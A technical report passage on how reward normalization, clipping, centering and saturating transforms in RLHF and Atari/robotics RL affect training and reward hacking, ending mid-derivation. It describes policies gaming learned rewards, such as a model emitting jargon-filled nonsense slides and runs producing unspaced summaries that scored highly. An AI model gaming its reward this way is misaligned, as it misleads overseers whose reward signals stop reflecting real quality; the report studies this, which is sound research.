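# Reward Normalization, Clipping and Centering in Reinforcement Learning, and Their Effect on Reward Hacking

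## From reward score to training update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the language model on human-written examples. People then compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

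Engineers often adjust the raw score before using it in the third step. They may subtract an average, divide by a standard deviation, cap the score at a maximum, or pass it through a curve that flattens as the score grows. They do this mostly to keep training stable, but the adjustment also determines how much extra reward the language model gets for a higher score, and a higher score does not always mean a better response.

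The score is a *proxy reward*: the quantity that training maximizes in place of what people actually want. Some experiments add a *gold reward*, a stand-in for the true objective that serves only for measurement, often a larger reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the word *overoptimization* for pushing on the proxy until it harms the true objective, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Reward hacking and reward gaming are other names for the same thing, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*

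*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small Gemma model trained on unprocessed scores. Asked for presentation slides on VLSI (the design of very dense computer chips) in aerospace and defence, the model answered with "adaptive aeronautical nebulae, sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks", which is full of technical and aerospace vocabulary but meaningless. The training signal can look normal when this happens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, and two of its runs with a one-billion-parameter model ended up producing summaries with no spaces between words. Those two runs reached higher training rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries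 to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

### Why reward scores have no zero

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Its training data contain no such numbers, only records of which of two responses to a prompt somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

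Reward model training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is logistic regression on score differences. For one Reddit post, a reward model that Huang and colleagues trained gave 2.87 to a summary from their language model and −1.66 to the human-written summary. The difference is 4.53 and $\sigma(4.53)$ is about 0.99, so the reward model in effect predicts that people would choose the first summary about 99% of the time.

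Adding 100 to both scores does not change the prediction. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because every comparison in the data is between two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues write the new reward model as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, which fits the data exactly as well as the old one for any function $C$ of the prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this. A score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another therefore do not show that the first response is better.

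The offset a reward model acquires in training is nearly arbitrary. Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times, changing only the random seed. The models' mean scores averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 between runs, which is larger than the typical spread of scores within one model (1.36).

The scale of the scores matters because doubling them all changes the reward model's predictions. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scored response, and a difference of 2 to 88%. One unit of reward therefore has a fixed meaning in log-odds in principle, but in practice this depends on how well the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that their model's confidence did not match its accuracy well on varied validation data.

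These papers set the missing zero point in two ways. Huang and colleagues, following the original OpenAI work, computed the average score of the human-written summaries and subtracted it using a bias term in the reward model, so that those summaries average 0. This shifts every score by the same constant, so the differences between prompts remain. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls each prompt's scores toward an average of zero. They needed this because they took the median score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset on each prompt.

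### One response through PPO

The model undergoing reinforcement learning is the *policy*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, was the usual choice for RLHF in its first years. Huang and colleagues print the rewards of one response under PPO, which will do as an example. The reward model gave it 4.50, and the training code attached that number to the last token, the marker that ends the text. All the other tokens received only a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

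$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt together with the tokens before $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, and $\beta$ the KL coefficient. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the sum of those logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. A token that the policy makes three times as likely as the reference model does therefore costs $0.05 \times \log 3$, or about 0.055.

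The penalty is the standard defence against overoptimization, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) suggests that it might work by keeping the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. It does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, and it also restricts the policy where the reward model is right. Published values of $\beta$ vary widely. *Secrets of RLHF* cites 0.001 from Anthropic and itself uses 0.05, while Fu and colleagues use 0.005. These values are hard to compare because each depends on the units of the reward it was used with, and those units differ.

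Suppose the log-ratios over the whole response add up to 10. The penalties then come to 0.5 and the response earns 4.0 in total. Whether 4.0 is good depends on what the policy normally earns on this prompt, and estimating that is the job of the *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from each point in the text. If the critic predicted 3.2 at the start, the response did better than expected by 0.8. This surplus is the *advantage*. PPO computes one for every token, by generalized advantage estimation, which starts at the last token and works backwards:

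$$\hat A_t = \big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\big) + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at token $t$, both $V$ and $\hat A$ are zero past the end of the text, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (Huang and colleagues set it to 1, which means no discount). With $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage is the 0.8 above. Smaller values of $\lambda$, usually 0.95, give more weight to the critic's later predictions and reduce noise. The update moves the policy's weights along $\hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, summed over tokens. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages have a stronger effect.

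Engineers process the reward at four places along this path.

1. The reward model's score. Here the processing acts on the 4.50 alone, before the KL penalty joins it. PPO-max, the recipe that *Secrets of RLHF* recommends, works this way: it normalizes and clips the score using the mean and variance of past scores, then adds the penalty.
2. The per-token reward, after the KL penalty. Rescaling at this point makes the 4.50 and the 0.055 shrink or grow together.
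3. The advantage. Many implementations shift and rescale the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and variance 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, gives the reason: without this step, a batch of uniformly high or low rewards can produce outsized gradients.
4. The optimizer. RLHF implementations commonly use Adam or a close variant, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient grows by a factor $c$, the numerator grows by $c$ and so does the denominator, and the step stays the same size, as *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, shows.

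Adam cancels a constant factor on the whole gradient, but not a factor that applies only to the reward score and not to the KL penalty, or one that changes from prompt to prompt. Rescaling rewards can therefore still affect training. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward scores after training had finished, and remarked that this probably makes no difference to reinforcement learning because Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss. But they had set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their runs, so rescaling the score could not have changed its weight relative to the penalty in those runs.

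Reward processing at the first two places also affects the critic, because the critic is trained on the processed reward. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), which reuses PPO critics to guide text generation, encountered this problem. A critic trained on rescaled per-token rewards predicts in the rescaled units, so its predictions can't simply be added to raw rewards.

### Groups of responses instead of a critic

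Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training models for mathematics. The critic in PPO is typically as large as the policy itself and has to learn a prediction for every token from a score that arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath run), the reward model scores them all, and each response's advantage is its score relative to its own group:

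$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. This method is called *group normalization*. *DeepSeekMath* remarks that it suits reward models trained on comparisons. The algebra above supports this, because the offset $C(x)$ is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

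GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, as a separate term with its own coefficient. In PPO, the penalty goes through the advantage calculation along with the score, whereas GRPO divides only the score by the standard deviation. The second of the four places therefore doesn't exist in GRPO, and group normalization happens where the score is converted into an advantage.

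### The operations, applied to five scores

*Reward normalization* replaces the score $r$ with $(r-\mu)/s$. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ may be fixed values from a sample of responses taken before training, or running statistics updated during training. *Reward scaling* divides $r$ by $s$ without subtracting $\mu$. *Min-max scaling* uses the minimum and maximum scores instead, replacing $r$ with $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$.

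*Reward whitening* applies the normalization formula to a batch's per-token rewards after the KL penalty has been applied. The code that Huang and colleagues describe then adds the mean back, so only the spread changes.

*Centering* subtracts a reference value from the reward, giving $r - r_{\text{ref}}$. The reference may be the average reward over the whole dataset, which leaves $C(x)$ in place, or the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes it.

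*Reward clipping* replaces any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Fu and colleagues test a fixed ceiling, $\min(r, 5)$, and a band of one running standard deviation on each side of the running mean. *Secrets of RLHF* normalizes the score first and then clips it to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, with $\delta$ as small as 0.3 in one setting.

A *saturating transformation* limits the score smoothly instead of cutting it off. Fu and colleagues propose $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. An older variant takes the logarithm, $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and sets $r_{\text{ref}}$ at the 85th percentile of a bell curve fitted to the reference scores.

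The table shows these transformations applied to the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12. The reference score is 2, and the fixed statistics are a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column is the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the second and third highest.

| Operation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
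| Centering | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Normalization, fixed statistics | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 9 |
| Running or group normalization, statistics from these five scores | −0.83 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 1.95 | 9 |
| Whitening, mean added back | 2.77 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 5.55 | 9 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Clipping at 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
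| Normalization, then clipping at ±0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Sigmoid of centered score | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Log-sigmoid of centered score | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.8 |

Subtraction and division can make all the differences between scores larger or smaller, but the step from 3 to 12 remains nine times the step from 2 to 3. Clipping and the sigmoids change that ratio. After the sigmoid, the step from 3 to 12 is only a little larger than the step from 2 to 3, and under the log-sigmoid it is smaller. Tight clipping after normalization also makes the three lowest scores identical.

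Even where the 9-point gap between the top two scores is kept, the normalized scores depend on which statistics are used. With fixed statistics, the top score of 12 becomes 5.00. With statistics from the five scores themselves, it becomes only 1.95, because the 12 inflates the standard deviation used as the divisor. Including the 12 also moves a score of 3 from +1.34, the best of the other four, to −0.14, slightly below average, so the GRPO update would make that response less likely.

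Sources use the same names for different steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "normalization" for squeezing scores between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving them mean 0 and variance 1. *Don't throw away your value model!* uses "normalization" for giving response scores mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and "whitening" for the step on per-token rewards. This report follows that paper's usage. Huang and colleagues use "reward normalization" for a step that only subtracts a mean. Saying that a system "normalizes rewards" is therefore not very informative without the formula and the point where it is applied.

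### Other things called clipping

PPO is famous for clipping, but what it clips is not the reward. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the objective offers nothing for raising it further on that batch. Schulman and colleagues introduced this so that training could take several steps on the same batch without the policy lurching away. The advantage itself stays as it was. A token with an advantage of 8 still pushes ten times as hard as one with 0.8 until it reaches the limit, and on the next batch the limit starts afresh from the new policy. When training takes only one step per batch, $\rho_t$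 is always 1 and, as Lambert notes, the clip never comes into play. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling, so ratio clipping would have done nothing there.

*Value clipping* limits how far the critic's prediction can move from its earlier prediction in one update. Huang and colleagues also set this limit to 0.2, but it is in units of reward, so rescaling the reward makes it looser or tighter. Rescaling does not change the limit on $\rho_t$ in this way. Fu and colleagues also cap the overall size of the gradient. Unlike reward clipping, none of these methods caps the reward a response can receive.

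Overoptimization depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly a difference in proxy reward moves the policy, relative to whatever holds the policy back. Operations differ in whether they change that pressure, at what point in training, and on which responses. Halving every score weakens both the pressure toward a response that scored 12 and the pressure to move from a 0 to a 3, while a ceiling at 5 weakens only the first. Which is preferable depends on whether the response that scored 12 is the best answer in the batch or the slides about celestial gardens, and no formula in the table distinguishes between them.

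## Reward processing in published code and engineering studies

Engineers clipped and rescaled rewards for years before anyone trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, and many of their practices carried over into the code for language models. The early work used video games and simulated robots, where the reward comes from the game or physics simulator rather than a learned model. Researchers could therefore measure how each operation affected the score they wanted to raise.

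### Clipping and its cost in Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network) is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. For each possible move, it predicts an *action value*, the total reward to expect from then on, and it picks the move with the highest prediction. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, used one network design and one set of training settings for seven games. Atari games have very different scoring scales. Across the 57 games of the standard benchmark, top scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). During training, DQN therefore received 1 for any positive reward and −1 for any negative one, which limited the size of its prediction errors and let one learning rate work in every game. Later versions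 clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

The 2013 paper already acknowledged that clipping kept DQN from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet brings 25 points and a ghost anything from 100 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a program trained this way maximizes how often it scores rather than its total score. In Pong, where no reward is larger than 1, clipping changes nothing. It also does surprisingly little harm in many other Atari games because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit the way those games are built. There is no reason to expect the same of other tasks.

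Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the true rewards while keeping the numbers manageable. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and normalizes the *target*, the number the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets $Y$ and trains the network to output $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. Multiplying the output by $\sigma$ and adding $\mu$ converts the prediction back to points.

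This has an awkward side effect. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, every prediction changes with them, including predictions about situations that the new data did not touch. Pop-Art cancels this by adjusting the weights $W$ and bias $b$ of the network's last layer at the same moment:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

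Suppose $\mu$ is 10, $\sigma$ is 4, and the network outputs 0.5 for some position, which means $0.5 \times 4 + 10 = 12$ points. A few large rewards then move $\mu$ to 20 and $\sigma$ to 8. Without the correction, an output of 0.5 would now mean 24 points. The correction changes the output to −1, which still means 12 points.

Pop-Art also updates its running statistics before it normalizes each new target, so an extreme target increases the number it is divided by. This limits the size of normalized targets, so running normalization of this kind also acts as a very loose form of clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the statistics, no normalized target can exceed 100 in size, however large the raw target is.

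"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compared Pop-Art with reward clipping on all 57 Atari games, using Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. Without either method, the typical size of the gradient varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping narrowed the range to almost four orders of magnitude and Pop-Art to less than two. Pop-Art's final scores, measured relative to human players, were at least as good as clipping's in 32 games. The median difference was only +0.4%, but the mean was +34%, because scores on individual games changed a great deal in both directions.

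In Ms. Pac-Man, the program with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts, and its score went up. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The program with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art program's lower score partly to discounting, which was so heavy that both programs only optimized rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

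In Time Pilot, the unclipped reward was the true score, so it had no errors for clipping to remove, yet training on the clipped reward still produced a higher true score. Better results from clipping a learned reward therefore do not show that clipping worked by removing the reward model's errors.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single program to play 57 Atari games. Adding Pop-Art raised its median score from about 60% of human performance to 110% with clipped rewards, and from close to 0% to 101% with unclipped rewards. Clipping alone was evidently not enough to put the games on a common scale, presumably because some games give rewards far more often than others.

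Researchers then began to favor *target compression* over Pop-Art. This method passes the action values through a squashing function. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, and the one that the record-setting program Agent57 used. Unlike dividing by a standard deviation, squashing shrinks large errors and leaves small ones nearly unchanged, so it changes the focus of the network's learning, as *Return-based Scaling* observes.

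Simple algorithms are still sensitive to reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, an older relative of PPO that also has a policy and a critic, on the game Catch. A2C scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 when every reward was multiplied by 1,000, although multiplying by a constant does not change which way of playing is best. Adding Pop-Art brought the score back to 0.996. When rewards were multiplied by 0.001, A2C played at about the level of chance with or without Pop-Art.

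### The unreported parts of PPO

OpenAI's implementation of PPO, in its Baselines code library, includes additions to the algorithm that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine of them, two of which process the reward.

The first addition is reward scaling. The code keeps a running total of discounted rewards, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that total, without subtracting a mean. The total can vary much more or less than single rewards do. For example, if a robot earns 1 point at every step, its rewards don't vary, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its running total climbs from 1 towards 100. Dividing by the spread of the total suits the critic, which has to predict accumulated reward. The second addition clips the rewards to a fixed range, usually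 ±5 or ±10.

Engstrom and colleagues tested reward scaling together with three other additions: value clipping, a special network initialization, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained simulated robots with all 16 combinations, tuning the learning rate for each and using five random seeds. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and the best results needed all three. They lacked the computing power to test the remaining additions, including reward clipping, in the same way.

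The study also compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), each with and without the full set of implementation changes. The numbers are average rewards on three simulated bodies.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
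| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with tuned additions, no ratio clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's reward by 17% to 20%. Adding them mattered more than switching from TRPO to PPO, and PPO without its ratio clipping still beat PPO without the additions on all three bodies. The table doesn't show how much of this came from the reward processing, because the additions were made together.

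For the variant in the last row, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions on each body. The best-performing reward limits in the search were ±2.5 for Hopper, ±10 for Humanoid and ±30 for Walker2d. The divisors also differed. Rewards were divided by the spread of single rewards for Hopper and Walker2d, and by the spread of accumulated rewards for Humanoid. These hyperparameter search results may be partly due to chance, but they don't support the idea of one correct clipping range.

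A month later, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues published a much larger study from Google, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They built a single program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies. For the normalization experiments, they drew 2,000 random configurations per body, trained each with three seeds, and measured how well the best 5% did under each setting.

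*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* did not test reward scaling itself. The closest thing it tested was normalizing the critic's targets with a running mean and standard deviation, as in Pop-Art. This was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The researchers were not sure why the scale of the targets mattered so much, but suspected that it changed how fast the critic learned. Normalizing the advantages in each minibatch, now routine in RLHF code, made little difference. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

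Engstrom and colleagues needed reward scaling for their best results on Walker2d. This is in tension with the finding on target normalization but doesn't strictly contradict it. Reward scaling changes the numbers that reach both the policy and the critic, whereas target normalization changes only how the critic represents its predictions, and the two programs differed in many other settings. These studies don't establish a general rule about normalization in PPO, and Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend checking whether it helps.

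### OpenAI's 2019 code

Learned rewards gave researchers a new reason to normalize. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, using the same kind of comparison model that RLHF uses today. They normalized the learned reward to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. They wrote that this was typical practice but especially appropriate here, because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. They also averaged several reward models, normalizing each one first to put them on a common scale.

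Two years later OpenAI applied the method to language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. They normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues, who first reproduced this 2019 code before turning to the later summarization work, describe how the code does it. It multiplies each raw score by a *gain* $g$ and adds a *bias* $b$:

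$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -g\,\mu_D$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores on a sample of reference responses. If those scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 4.5 becomes 0.75. The code applies the KL penalty after this normalization. It performs the normalization both before and after training the reward model, and because the reference model never changes, a score of 0 always means that a response is as good as an average reference response.

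Ziegler and colleagues normalized rewards to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training. In some runs they went on collecting human judgments during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a newly randomized last layer. Reward models that differ only in their random seed can have very different average scores, as the previous section described, so without normalization the rewards could have jumped at every retraining. Normalization also made it easier to set a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted each continuation to have a full stop near the end, and gave any response without one a reward of −1, which after normalization is one standard deviation below the average reference response. On raw scores with an arbitrary offset, −1 might have been below the average for one reward model and above it for another.

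The rest of the code rescales the numbers twice more. After adding the KL penalty, it whitens the per-token rewards in each minibatch but keeps their mean. In an example from Huang and colleagues, nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0 come out between 0.05 and 3.15, still averaging 1.6. Unlike the gain, this step rescales the score and the penalty together. The code then computes the advantages and whitens those too, this time removing the mean. Adam's scaling of the gradient amounts to a fourth rescaling, after the gain and the two whitening steps.

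Copies of this code can also compute the variance differently. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values $n$, while PyTorch by default divides by $n-1$. In the nine-number example, the lowest reward becomes 0.05 with $n$ and 0.14 with $n-1$. The difference is negligible with thousands of tokens in a batch, but noticeable with a handful of responses in a group.

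Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with Adam. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, and PyTorch's version makes that constant much smaller in the first steps of training than TensorFlow's does. With the same nominal settings, two epochs of training in PyTorch moved the policy about six times as far in KL divergence as in TensorFlow. One token became 1.8 times as likely as before in PyTorch, while the largest such increase in TensorFlow was 1.2 times. The problem was worse in larger models. In one run with GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence jumped to 17.5, against a target of 6, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign of overoptimization.

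Adam cancels a constant factor on the gradient only when the gradient is large compared with the small constant in Adam's denominator. That constant was evidently large enough to matter in these runs, so the cancellation was only approximate and Adam did not make the scale of the reward entirely irrelevant.

The target of 6 is a KL divergence, and a separate mechanism uses it to adjust the KL coefficient $\beta$. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues let the code change $\beta$ by up to 2% per update. It raises $\beta$ when the KL divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below. In the long run, the size of the rewards should matter less with this controller than with a fixed $\beta$, because larger rewards push the policy further from the reference model and the controller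 then raises $\beta$ to compensate.

### Laboratory papers after 2019

OpenAI's next widely used recipe, for InstructGPT, was simpler as published. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes only a bias, set so that responses written by the human labelers score 0 on average. The paper justifies this by noting that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's training loss. In the 2019 recipe, 0 had been the average score of the reference model's responses. The 2022 paper doesn't mention dividing by a standard deviation, and without that step the scores would stay in their original units of log-odds.

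Other researchers have not always described this step accurately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, says that earlier work normalized rewards to mean zero "to ensure a reward function with lower variance". But subtracting one number from every score doesn't change the variance. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt can reduce it by removing differences between prompts, but OpenAI's 2019 code computes a single mean over the whole sample.

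Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes its reward processing in more detail than most papers. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If a prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. A sigmoid had put these scores between 0 and 1. Meta reversed it with the logit function and then whitened the result, which is reward normalization in the terms used here.

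Undoing the sigmoid widens the gaps between scores near the top of the range. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise of 2.3 after the logit, nearly six times the increase produced by a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Saturating transformations flatten this region, so Meta's recipe has the opposite effect from the sigmoid rewards that other researchers later proposed against reward hacking.

*Llama 2* says the whitening was done to increase stability and to balance the reward properly against the KL penalty, which the paper credits with reducing reward hacking. If the penalty does reduce hacking, then the whitening also affects hacking, because it sets the balance between reward and penalty. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ varied with model size and was 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. Meta did not publish a comparison without whitening.

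Other groups handled part of the normalization while training the reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which covers a family of Chinese chat models, reports that the distribution of the reward model's scores fluctuated a lot during training. The team added a loss term that pulls the scores towards a bell curve centred on zero. The stated aim was to stabilize training, as it was for PPO-max, the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that normalizes and clips scores.

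*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends centering, which it defines as subtracting the policy's average score on the same prompt. It says that TRL, Hugging Face's open library for this kind of training, implements centering through a setting called `center_rewards_coefficient`. By the guide's own description, however, that setting adds a penalty on non-zero average rewards to the reward model's training loss, much like the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used. The penalty encourages scores to average about zero on the training data, but it is not applied during reinforcement learning. Turning on the setting therefore does not subtract the policy's current average, which changes as the policy improves.

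The same guide suggests dividing the reward by the length of the response, to correct reward models that favour long answers. This works as intended only on positive scores, which is a problem because the scores' zero point is arbitrary. A score of 4 becomes 0.04 per token over 100 tokens and 0.02 over 200, so the longer response gets the lower reward. But a score of −4 becomes −0.04 over 100 tokens and −0.02 over 200, so the longer response gets the higher reward.

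Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that language models do not need all of PPO's safeguards, which were designed for networks that start from random weights, where a single bad update can ruin a run. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so destructive updates should be rare. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, ratio clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. Removing it, along with value clipping and a normalization of the loss, did not worsen the reward curves.

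"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" recommends a simpler method than PPO, called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others, without dividing by a standard deviation. With the five scores from the previous section (0, 1, 2, 3 and 12), the top response gets an advantage of 12 − 1.5 = 10.5, compared with 1.95 under group normalization. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated RLOO's output better than the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO's. RLOO and PPO differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, but it shows that a language model can train well without that step.

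### What the engineers measured

In Atari and simulated robotics, the reward before processing is the true objective, so overoptimization in the sense used here cannot appear in those experiments. When reward scaling helps a simulated robot walk, it helps the program increase its reward faster. With an imperfect reward model, increasing the reward faster could lead to better or worse results on the true objective.

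The language model studies could in principle have detected the difference, but they weren't designed to. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward in their main experiments and published no comparison without normalization. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and the labelers liked this, possibly because they relied on simple rules of thumb when checking accuracy. Rescaling the reward could not have fixed that flaw in the human judgments. Ahmadian and colleagues list reward model overoptimization among the things they did not study. They also reported win rates from the point in training where the reward model's score on test prompts was highest. If a run had overoptimized, its real quality could well have started to fall before that point.

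The widespread use of reward normalization is also weak evidence that whitening works, because the projects share code and did not each discover this independently. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 code took its PPO from OpenAI's Baselines, the same library whose unreported additions Engstrom and colleagues catalogued, and later RLHF projects reproduced that 2019 code detail by detail.

Engineers are also more likely to remove settings that cause divergence than settings that cause overoptimization. Divergence is obvious within hours, but an overoptimized run can look like a success, with a smooth, rising reward curve, until somebody reads the outputs. Engineers who choose their reward processing from these curves will keep a setting that speeds up hacking as readily as one that speeds up real improvement.

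## The algebra of shifting and rescaling rewards

Subtracting a constant from a reward or dividing it by a positive constant preserves the relative sizes of the differences between rewards, so algebra can predict most of the effect on a policy. The analysis starts with the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For each prompt $x$, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

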